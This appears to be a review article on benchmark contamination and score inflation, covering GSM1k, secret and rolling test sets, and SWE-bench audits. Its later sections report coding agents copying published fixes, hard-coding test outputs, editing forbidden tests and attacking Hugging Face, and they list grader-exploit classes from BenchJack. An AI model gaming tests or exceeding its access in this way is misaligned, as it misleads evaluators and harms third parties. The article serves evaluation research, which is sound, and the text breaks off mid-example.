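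In a more realistic experiment with less exposure, the researchers mixed four reworded copies of each practised question into 10,000 ordinary training examples, a rate they estimated from Olmo 3's data. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised half than the same models trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without copies got worse late in training.

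Even this rate of duplication is probably unrealistically high for MuSR. The estimate of four copies per 10,000 examples comes from MBPP, whose exercises are very common, while the search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's data. All 125 practised questions were also copied at this rate simultaneously, so MuSR-like material made up 5% of the training examples. The experiment shows that practice on some of a benchmark's questions can raise scores on the rest, but it is weak evidence of how much such practice has inflated the scores of models in use.

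The Olmo team's comparison suggests the effect of contamination varies by benchmark. They trained two versions of the model on 100 billion tokens in the middle phase of its training, with and without the contaminated documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports substantial differences on some benchmarks, such as the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, and none on others. On a set of LeetCode programming problems, both versions scored close to zero. Some of the differences may not come from memorised answers, because the team had also removed the benchmarks' official training examples.

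### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an old test

The most direct way to detect contamination is to rebuild the test, as Recht and colleagues did with ImageNet. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

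The new ImageNet images were slightly harder than the originals, so Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways that their new problems were not harder than GSM8K's. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two language models that predated GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

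The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The first version of the study reported 13%, which later papers still quote. With about 1,200 questions in each test, the difference between two scores near 70% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so an eight-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of two or three points for a single model could easily be. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger gaps, as one would expect if they had partly memorised the questions.

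The strongest models of 2024 showed almost no gap. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, but Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. In the Mistral family, only the largest model had no gap, and a company would be unlikely to clean the data for just one of its models. Overfitted models could also reason. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

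Evaluators can also alter existing questions instead of writing new ones, but this may make the questions harder or less clear. A 2024 study from Apple, GSM-Symbolic, added an irrelevant sentence to school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reproduced the drop with newly generated sentences, then used GPT-5.5 to remove every problem in which the extra sentence might reasonably affect the answer, which left only 117 of 945 problems. On those, GPT-4o and two newer Claude models lost at most two points, which was within the noise.

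### Scores before and after the training cutoff

Another way to look for contamination is to compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. LiveCodeBench allows this comparison for programming because it records the release dates of the contest problems it collects. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on problems released after their cutoffs. They may have memorised the earlier problems, or the later ones may have been harder.

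Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that each problem's original solution still worked. On the reworded problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after the cutoff. If the drop had occurred because later problems were harder, rewording should not have removed it, since the solutions were the same. This suggests the models had memorised the original wording, although the rewording may also have made some problems easier to understand.

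Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with research papers in mathematics and physics. When asked to fill in words blanked out of the abstracts, most models did worse on papers from after their training cutoff, typically by one to five points. On multi-step questions that a language model wrote from the papers' theorems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on the later papers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, so questions can become easier or harder over time. They also warn that a model whose score doesn't drop may still have trained on the source material.

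Repetition probably explains why this result differs from the MuSR experiment, in which reworded copies did raise scores. The models in that experiment trained on several reworded versions of each question up to ten times, whereas a contest problem or a paper may appear only a few times in text scraped from the web.

Other recent comparisons are mixed. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did 14.4% better on contest problems from before its cutoff than on later ones, and that o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had smaller gaps in the same direction. But only a fifth of the problems came after Gemini's cutoff, and in some contests the effect was mixed or reversed, possibly because difficulty varied from year to year.

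*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published scientific findings, sorts its 40 tasks by difficulty before comparing scores on tasks from before and after a model's cutoff. An agent running on o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before its cutoff and 42.1 on later ones. On hard tasks, it scored higher on the later ones, 20.1 compared with 12.2. Scores were not consistently higher on older tasks, but with so few tasks in each group, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

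A drop in scores after the cutoff is therefore a reason to suspect contamination, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much contamination there is. GSM1k gives stronger evidence because its makers checked the difficulty of the new questions against that of the old ones.

### Permanent secrecy, a reserve, or constant replacement

Keeping a test set permanently secret blocks the usual ways its questions get into training data, but the set must then stay secret through every evaluation. If it leaks once, it loses its value, and the organiser may not find out about the leak.

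In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) divide a benchmark of 1,670 questions based on Thai court decisions into three sets. They keep 500 questions as a secret test, publish 498 similar ones with a canary string in every file, and hold the other 672 in reserve to replace the test if it leaks. They also compare each model's public and secret scores, and consider a model that scores much higher on the public questions to have trained on them. For the 13 models they ran on all the questions, the two scores differed by 0.05 points out of 10 on average and by at most 0.16.

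A large gap would be good evidence of that, but a small gap doesn't rule it out. In the MuSR experiment, practice on one half raised scores on the other half by almost the same amount, so comparing the two would not have revealed the practice. The reserve is also less useful than its size suggests, because it can't supply a second secret test with the same number of questions from each area. The first test takes 29 or 30 questions from each of 17 areas of law, and the smallest area, securities and finance, has only 56 in all.

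Rolling replacement means regularly swapping in new questions, on the assumption that old ones will leak. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) gives the example of LiveBench, which keeps drawing new questions from recent sources. DAPLab's *Live Kernel Crash Resolution* (2026) similarly uses newly reported crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The agent has to reproduce each crash, find the cause and write a patch that stops it without breaking anything else. The organisers don't need to keep old tasks secret because they expect to replace them.

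Rolling questions make it harder to compare models over time. If a model from June beats one from January on different questions, it may be better or it may have had an easier set. The organiser can rerun the old model on the new questions, but only if it is still available. When Zhang and colleagues returned to LiveCodeBench for *Test of Time*, the developers of two of the models in the original comparison had withdrawn them.

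Writing new questions also takes money and effort. About a third of the 2,108 problems first written for GSM1k failed review because a second person got a different answer. Harder subjects need experts. One host of Epoch AI's podcast said that some recent benchmarks cost millions of dollars to build, and that models score near the top on many of them within months.

### New questions with old answers

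A model may already have seen the answer to a newly written question. The secret questions in NitiBench+ are newly worded, but their correct answers are taken word for word from court decisions dating from 1949 to 2026, which a model may have seen in training. The top model on its leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 7.78 out of 10 with a tool for searching the statutes and 7.40 from memory alone. The score from memory may mostly reflect knowledge of Thai law, which the benchmark is meant to test, but it can't be separated from memory of how particular cases ended.

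Forecasting questions are even more exposed if the event has already happened, because a model trained on news of the outcome can answer without forecasting. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares how models rank on 208 such questions with how they rank on 94 whose outcomes came after the models' training data ended. The rank correlation was only 0.53. Claude Opus fell from second to ninth, and the small Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Some of this is noise, since 94 questions is a small sample, and the researchers had collected about half of them separately.

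Even a question from after the training cutoff may have a known answer by the time of the test. Kernel developers discuss crashes and post patches in public, so a model with web access may be able to find the fix for last month's crash. To prevent this, the organiser has to block the web or run the test before anyone publishes a fix. Live tournaments use questions whose answers do not exist yet, so models cannot learn the answers in training or look them up.

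### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot correct questions they cannot see, so users of a secret test depend on the organiser's own checks. Cruz and Aji mention GSM8k-Platinum, a version of GSM8K from which researchers had removed faulty questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many as Claude. The faulty questions had hidden this difference, and researchers could find them only because GSM8K was public.

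A benchmark's sponsor may also have access to its secret questions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and could see most of the problems and solutions. The public learned of this only around December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. The benchmark's makers said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. They admitted they should have been more open about the arrangement, and set aside some problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

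A promise not to train on the problems is a weak safeguard, because a sponsor with the solutions can keep that promise and still score its own models on the problems repeatedly, then release the version that does best. Epoch AI, which makes FrontierMath, has since added a collection of unsolved research problems. No sponsor can see the solutions in advance because nobody has them, but a program can check a proposed solution.

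Whoever runs the model sees the questions. To test commercial models on GSM1k, Zhang and colleagues had to send the questions to the companies' servers. They believed that companies do not usually train on such data, but they held back a few finished problems in case they were wrong. An organiser can avoid this risk with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

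### The LLM Olympiad

Cruz and Aji propose an occasional exam whose tasks stay secret until it is over. Outside contributors send in tasks, and a committee confidentially selects which ones to use. Developers know the rules and computing limits in advance, but not what types of task to expect. They submit a fixed version of their model before anyone outside the committee sees a question. The organisers run every entry with the same software, then publish the tasks, scoring code and results.

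The organisers would publish a hash of the encrypted files in advance to show that they have not changed the tasks since. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file would almost certainly change the code. Task writers could not enter models in the same round.

The order of events is the strongest part of the design, because developers can no longer train on the tasks or tune to them once they have handed over their models. Hiding the types of task also addresses the MuSR problem, since developers have no public half to practise on. Because the organisers publish everything afterwards, outsiders can eventually check for errors and for overlap with training data, which they cannot do with a permanently secret test.

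The guarantee is weaker for models that companies run on their own servers. The company could change the model during the exam or pass questions to another system, and the organisers would have to trust that it had not. But a leak to the company would do less lasting damage than a leak of GSM1k, because the tasks are due to become public anyway.

Cruz and Aji have not yet tried the idea. They acknowledge that a small set of tasks may favour some models by chance. An annual exam would not measure models released between sittings, and the organisers would need a completely new set of good tasks each year.

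### How many datasets must a developer train on to reach first place?

On a leaderboard that combines dozens of datasets, a developer gains little by training on one leaked dataset. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many datasets a developer would need to train on to rig the ranking. It treats the leaderboard as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates, so training on a dataset is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot.

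The calculation is simplest for a leaderboard that ranks models by their average score. Suppose there are m datasets and the model is Δ points behind the leader on average. Let G₁ be the most it could gain on any single dataset, G₂ the next most, and so on. The developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m · Δ.

On a test that averages scores across 57 subjects, a model that is 10 points behind has to gain a total of 570 points across the subjects. If it scores 50% on its weakest subjects and training would raise each of them to 100%, training on 12 of them is enough to close the gap.

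Gordienko and colleagues applied this to 22 models on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and to 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. They compared four ways of combining the results. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each dataset, averaged across datasets. Pairwise majority puts a model first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half of the datasets. The table gives the number of datasets the median model would need.

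| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Mean win rate is harder to rig than the mean because it ignores the size of a lead. A developer can make up a large deficit in the mean by turning a few very bad results into perfect ones, but each of those improvements raises the mean win rate only according to how many rivals the model overtakes on that test.

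Developers have the most reason to cheat when their model is already close to first place, so the median model matters less than those near the top. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would be enough to put 14% of the models in first place under the mean and 5% under mean win rate. Those are three models and one model out of 22, and both counts include the existing leader, which needs no extra training. On BIG-Bench Hard, pairwise majority was the hardest rule to rig with five tasks or fewer, at 0.33% of models against 0.49% for mean win rate, although the margins of error overlap. The advantage of mean win rate is therefore less certain at the top of the table than the medians suggest.

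With mean win rate, adding a model can also change the order of the others, as Hardt warned. Partly for this reason, Stanford University's HELM leaderboard switched from mean win rate to mean score for a new ranking in 2025.

The calculations make cheating look easier than it is, because they assume that a model trained on a dataset gets a perfect score on it and does no worse on the others. They also assume that the model does no better on the others, which may make cheating look harder than it is. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP exercises, its score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. If a leaderboard contains several datasets of the same kind, a developer may need to train on fewer of them than the table indicates.

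## How do agents raise unit-test pass rates without doing the task?

Developers train on test questions before an evaluation, but a coding agent can also inflate its own score during the evaluation, because it can search files, run programs and often reach the web. The agent earns the point for anything that makes the benchmark's automatic tests pass.

### How SWE-bench turns a fixed bug into a task

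SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its makers collected bugs that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. *UTBoost* (2025) counts 2,294 tasks. Each task pairs an issue, the public report of a problem, with the change that fixed it. The agent receives the issue and a copy of the project from just before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of edits to the code.

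Developers usually add tests when they fix a bug, and SWE-bench grades agents with those tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Others pass both before and after the real fix, and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent doesn't see any of these tests, and it solves the task only if all of them pass.

This method yields thousands of real bugs with little effort. But the developers wrote their tests to check their own fix, not every fix that would work. Because the fix is public, a model may have learned it in training or may find it during the evaluation.

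OpenAI tried to remove the faulty tasks in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this benchmark soon became standard in announcements of new models.

### Correct fixes that fail the tests

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

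The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required some detail of the original fix. One task concerns a tool in the Pylint project that draws diagrams of Python code. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent could make the diagrams show type hints correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

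In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, a single change to the mathematics library SymPy had resolved three issues. The tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

These 138 tasks were hard for a strong model, so the 59.4% figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. That share is 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only three points above the record at the time.

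A model that has memorised the original fix is more likely to pass tests like these. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited both for one task when given only the task's identifier. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI published examples but no overall rate. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised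 other developers to use SWE-bench Pro.

### The successor had similar faults

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Its tasks are longer and cover several programming languages, and 731 of the tasks are public. Each task description adds a list of requirements to the original issue, which should prevent cases like `get_annotation`. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes it as resistant to contamination and reports that the best models solved 23% of the tasks. Eight months later, the best score was 80.3%.

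OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that an automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

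Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers most often complained that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. For about another 25%, the main fault would tend to make a correct solution fail. If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 75% without cheating. The best model scored 80%, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing the missing requirement or through prior exposure to the original fix.

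Scale AI has since repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the review, which took 23 engineers 404 hours. If an instruction left out something the tests required, the reviewers added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its fix, then had to solve the new version from the text alone. If the tests were at fault, the reviewers usually discarded the task.

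Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, even though Dan and colleagues also blocked the ways of looking up answers. Faults in the tasks caused much of what had looked like a limit on the models' ability. Of 27 sampled tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any system before the repair.

### Looking up the known fix

Fair tests do not stop an agent from copying the original developers' published fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 study from the coding-software company Cursor, Jain examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor read the record of each run without knowing whether it had passed, and judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs.

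The agent found the published fix on the web in 57% of all runs, and in the project's version history, the record of past changes to its code, in another 9%. The agent's copy of that history should have ended just before the fix, but it still contained later changes, including the fix.

Jain then repeated the test in a sealed environment, without the history and with web access only to sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

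Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved most of the tasks whose answers it looked up. If it retrieved the answers for 63% of its successes, that is about 400 tasks, but it solved only about 100 fewer tasks when the environment was sealed. Dan and colleagues found a similar proportion for a frontier model that copied fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The share of answers that an agent retrieves is therefore a poor guide to how much its score is inflated.

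Retrieval can still distort comparisons between models. The table gives Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages, with each model at the highest effort setting tested. The differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
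| Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the open environment but by 6 in the sealed one, so more than half of the apparent progress between them depended on access to the web and the history. In the sealed environment, Opus 4.6 rises from last to third among these six models, and Composer falls from third to last.

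Some of the lost points may have been earned honestly, since sealing the environment also removes documentation and past changes that an honest programmer might consult. Jain gives no margins of error for the scores. Jain also notes that agents looked for answers more often when they were instructed to keep working without stopping.

Cursor sells a coding agent that competes with products from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also gains if people lose trust in public benchmarks, because its own benchmark, CursorBench, uses private code. But Cursor's model, Composer, lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the largest loss in the study, and a company would have little reason to invent a result that makes its own product look bad. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also found agents using both the history and the network when it set up the same benchmark. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes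 how the center blocked them.

### Do newer models look for the answer more often?

Training is a likely reason for the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, although Cursor's data can't establish this. Developers now train coding agents by reinforcement learning on tasks much like those in SWE-bench, rewarding them when the tests pass. If the training environment contains the fix, an agent gets the same reward for finding it as for working it out.

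Agents can find existing fixes in a project's version history. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model that did this during training at the AI developer Poolside. Its score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, with no matching rise on other benchmarks. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied fixes from the history, and working code from spare copies of the project, in both training and tests.

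More capable agents are also better at noticing that an answer exists. In one of Jain's examples, the agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug using the copy of the program already installed on its machine. The bug didn't appear, so the agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether agents search for leaked answers even when there are none to find. Nine models worked on 20 difficult tasks from large projects such as the Linux kernel, three times each, with no network access or later versions of the code. Nearly all the models searched anyway. They usually began with an honest attempt, turned to the project's history when they got stuck, and sometimes went on to search the rest of the disk. No model searched for answers on two of the easier tasks. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments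 that leaked answers.

The count probably includes some innocent behaviour, since an engineer may have good reasons to check what software is installed. Gui accepts this for one task involving a program that wouldn't build. That was also the only task on which Claude Opus 4.8 did anything that would fall under Gui's categories, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem.

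That conclusion is too strong, because Opus 4.8 is the same model that retrieved the fix in most of Cursor's runs. Gui's agents had no web access, which was the main route to the fix in Cursor's study, and they could read the code but not change it. The two studies also gave the model different instructions. Together, they suggest that a model's tendency to look for the answer depends heavily on the set-up.

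The trend may not have continued either. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, only 32 of 642 runs of the newer Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites. But Opus 5 can solve nearly all of the repaired tasks used in these runs, so it had less reason to search. In Cursor's data, the GPT models did not show the same increase as the Claude models. The evidence that newer models retrieve more is strongest for Claude between versions 4.6 and 4.8, and it does not establish a general rule.

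### Passing the visible tests with an unfinished program

If an agent can see the tests, it may write a program that passes them and does little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) measured this with 30 tasks that each require a complete program. The reference solutions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can select records, join two tables and group the results, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as

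Δ = s_visible − s_hidden,

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on most tasks, but the gaps varied widely and tended to be larger for bigger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Size is only a rough predictor, since it explained about a fifth of the variation.

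In one run, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler plainly cheated by storing the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table version because it selected versions by their visible scores, an extreme form of adaptive overfitting.

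Ordinary bugs also produce a positive gap, although Zhao and colleagues argue that any such gap reflects gaming. A programmer who works until the visible tests pass will leave the bugs that those tests can't reveal. Suppose each feature has a 90% chance of working in a new combination. A hidden test that combines four features then passes with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the gap is 34 points even though nobody cheated.

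Unintentional bugs would also make the gap grow with program size. Ten features can form 45 pairs, while a hundred can form 4,950, but SpecBench's largest tasks average about as many visible tests as its smallest (54 compared with 53). The visible tests therefore leave more of a large program unchecked.

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent built features that worked separately but did not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not use columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this was not deliberate.

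SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under continuous human supervision for a different project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Its developers had never used the visible tests, so the 14.5-point gap can't have come from gaming them. The compiler handled valid programs well, including combinations of features, but it accepted many invalid ones. The tests used in its development had not checked whether it rejected invalid programs.

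Δ is therefore a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it doesn't show whether the agent cheated. To find that out, a person or a language model has to read the code. EvilGenie, an earlier benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, found that language models detected reward hacking better than hidden tests did.

Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler. More tests seem to help when the agent can do the work but had no sign that anything was wrong.

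Weaker models had larger gaps on SpecBench, while Cursor found that newer models lose more in a sealed environment. Both can be true because the gaps have different causes. SpecBench's gap comes mostly from failing to build a coherent program, and stronger models fail less often. Cursor's gap is the number of extra points a model earns when it can access the known fix, and finding and applying that fix takes some skill.

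### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates cheating from honest failure by using tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench with tests changed to contradict the descriptions. If the description implies that a function should return 2, a changed test might expect 3. Agents had instructions to follow the description and not to modify the tests. An honest solution fails whether or not it is correct, so the pass rate directly measures cheating.

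With one expected value changed in each task's tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the short, self-contained LiveCodeBench problems. Some models mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others also wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. These figures don't measure cheating on SWE-bench itself, where agents can't see the tests, and they describe models from 2025.

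The instructions strongly affected how often agents cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if a test was wrong. On the equivalent SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a human, and GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. This option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

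OpenAI's audits suggest that ordinary benchmarks accidentally contain many impossible tasks. When no honest solution can pass a test, an agent must either fail or cheat, as in ImpossibleBench. Repairing such tests may therefore reduce cheating as well as make scores fairer.

Accidentally impossible tasks also played a part when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers, so better protection of the answers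 alone would not have removed their motive.

### Flaws in the grader

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in benchmarks before anybody exploited them. Their tool, BenchJack, directs an AI coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and try to get a high score without doing any of the tasks. They ran it on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and MLE-Bench, which tests machine learning engineering.

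BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a single task. Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. Half of them concern the boundary between the agent and the grader:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The grader runs material from the agent as code.
- The grader trusts reports that the agent can influence.
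- The agent has permissions that it doesn't need.

The other classes are answers the agent can access, loose text matching, gaps in the scoring rules, and language-model judges that a submission's text can influence.

These results show that benchmarks can be gamed, but they don't show whether models have done so. BenchJack studies the benchmark's code in advance, which an agent under test usually can't do, so its near-perfect score doesn't mean that published scores are fake.

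Wang and colleagues then had a second AI agent repair the benchmarks and let BenchJack attack them again. The repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks, but on six benchmarks BenchJack found new attacks that worked on a large share of the tasks. The other four, including SWE-bench Pro, had sounder designs, and after up to three rounds BenchJack could exploit under 10% of their tasks, down from nearly 100%. On WebArena and OSWorld the share fell to zero, though another attacker might still find an exploit.

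Repairs failed where the agent's work could still affect the grader, as on SWE-bench Verified. Patching helps little if the grader depends on an environment the agent can change, so the organiser has to move the grading elsewhere.

For SWE-bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues save the agent's patch, apply it to a fresh copy of the project and run the tests there. This caught a few cases in which an agent could not download a software component and faked it outside its patch. Those solutions passed in the agent's environment but failed in the fresh copy. A fake inside the patch would also end up in the fresh copy, so the team checks the patches for signs of forgery too.

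### Which repairs make the tasks less realistic?

Grading in a fresh environment makes a pass depend only on the submitted code, and it takes nothing away from the agent that a working programmer would have. Deleting later versions from a project's history makes the task more realistic, since a programmer fixing a new bug has no later versions to consult. Jain deleted the whole history, which goes further than necessary, because programmers often read past changes to find out why the code is as it is.

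Blocking web access has drawbacks because, as Adams and colleagues point out, searching for information is part of the work and some benchmark tasks can't be done offline. It can also be hard to say what counts as cheating. One of their agents found published code for a similar problem and drew on it without copying it, as a good engineer might. Blocking only selected sites is a compromise, but when Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, agents looked for the fixes in web archives and package collections. Dan and colleagues block everything except the connection to the model.

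A sealed score measures how well an agent can write a fix without outside help, and an open score measures how often it can obtain one by any means. Someone with a new bug needs an agent that can use the web when the fix isn't online, which neither score quite measures. Tasks based on private code or on bugs that nobody has fixed yet would measure this.

Clearer instructions make a benchmark fairer but less like ordinary work, since real bug reports seldom list every requirement. Dan and colleagues limit this loss of realism by stating what the program must do but not how the original fix did it. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* keeps instructions short and natural, and has an AI agent write tests that adapt to each submitted solution. These tests could accept a working fix whose function has an unexpected name. But two submissions may then face different tests, and any mistake by the agent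 that writes them affects the score.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero in ImpossibleBench, but it also lowered honest scores, and programmers can usually see the tests for their own code. Zhong and colleagues suggest making the tests read-only as a compromise, which stops an agent from editing them but not from writing code to suit them. Adding a rule against copying to the instructions is easier still. When Adams and colleagues did this, their model copied less often but did not stop, so a score under such a rule depends partly on how well the model obeys it.

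Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should trust a leaderboard without an audit trail. The organiser would publish audit results, the hidden requirements the tests assume, leak checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks, and would leave the tasks unchanged. The record should also include details of the set-up, because CAIS measured GPT-5.4 nano at 37.4% with one agent program and 52.1% with another. That difference is as large as the one that sealing the environment made for Opus 4.8.

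None of these repairs removes what a model remembers from training. Dan and colleagues tested models that came out after the fixes behind SWE-bench Pro V2 were public. They acknowledge that their protocol stops a model from looking up a fix but not from recalling one, so even Opus 5's 99.4% may include some recalled fixes.

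## Do puzzle benchmarks with hidden tasks resist targeted training?

Coding agents can look up a fix that somebody has already published. Puzzle benchmark makers can avoid this by inventing every task and keeping the scored ones secret. The best-known example is ARC-AGI ("Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus"), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill rather than how well it performs a familiar one, so each task needs a rule that the solver should not have seen before.

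### Inferring a rule from a few grids

In the first two versions, each task consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one new grid. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to the new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, the grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The rules rely only on basic knowledge, such as what objects and symmetry are.

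The files store each colour as a digit. In this small invented task, 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
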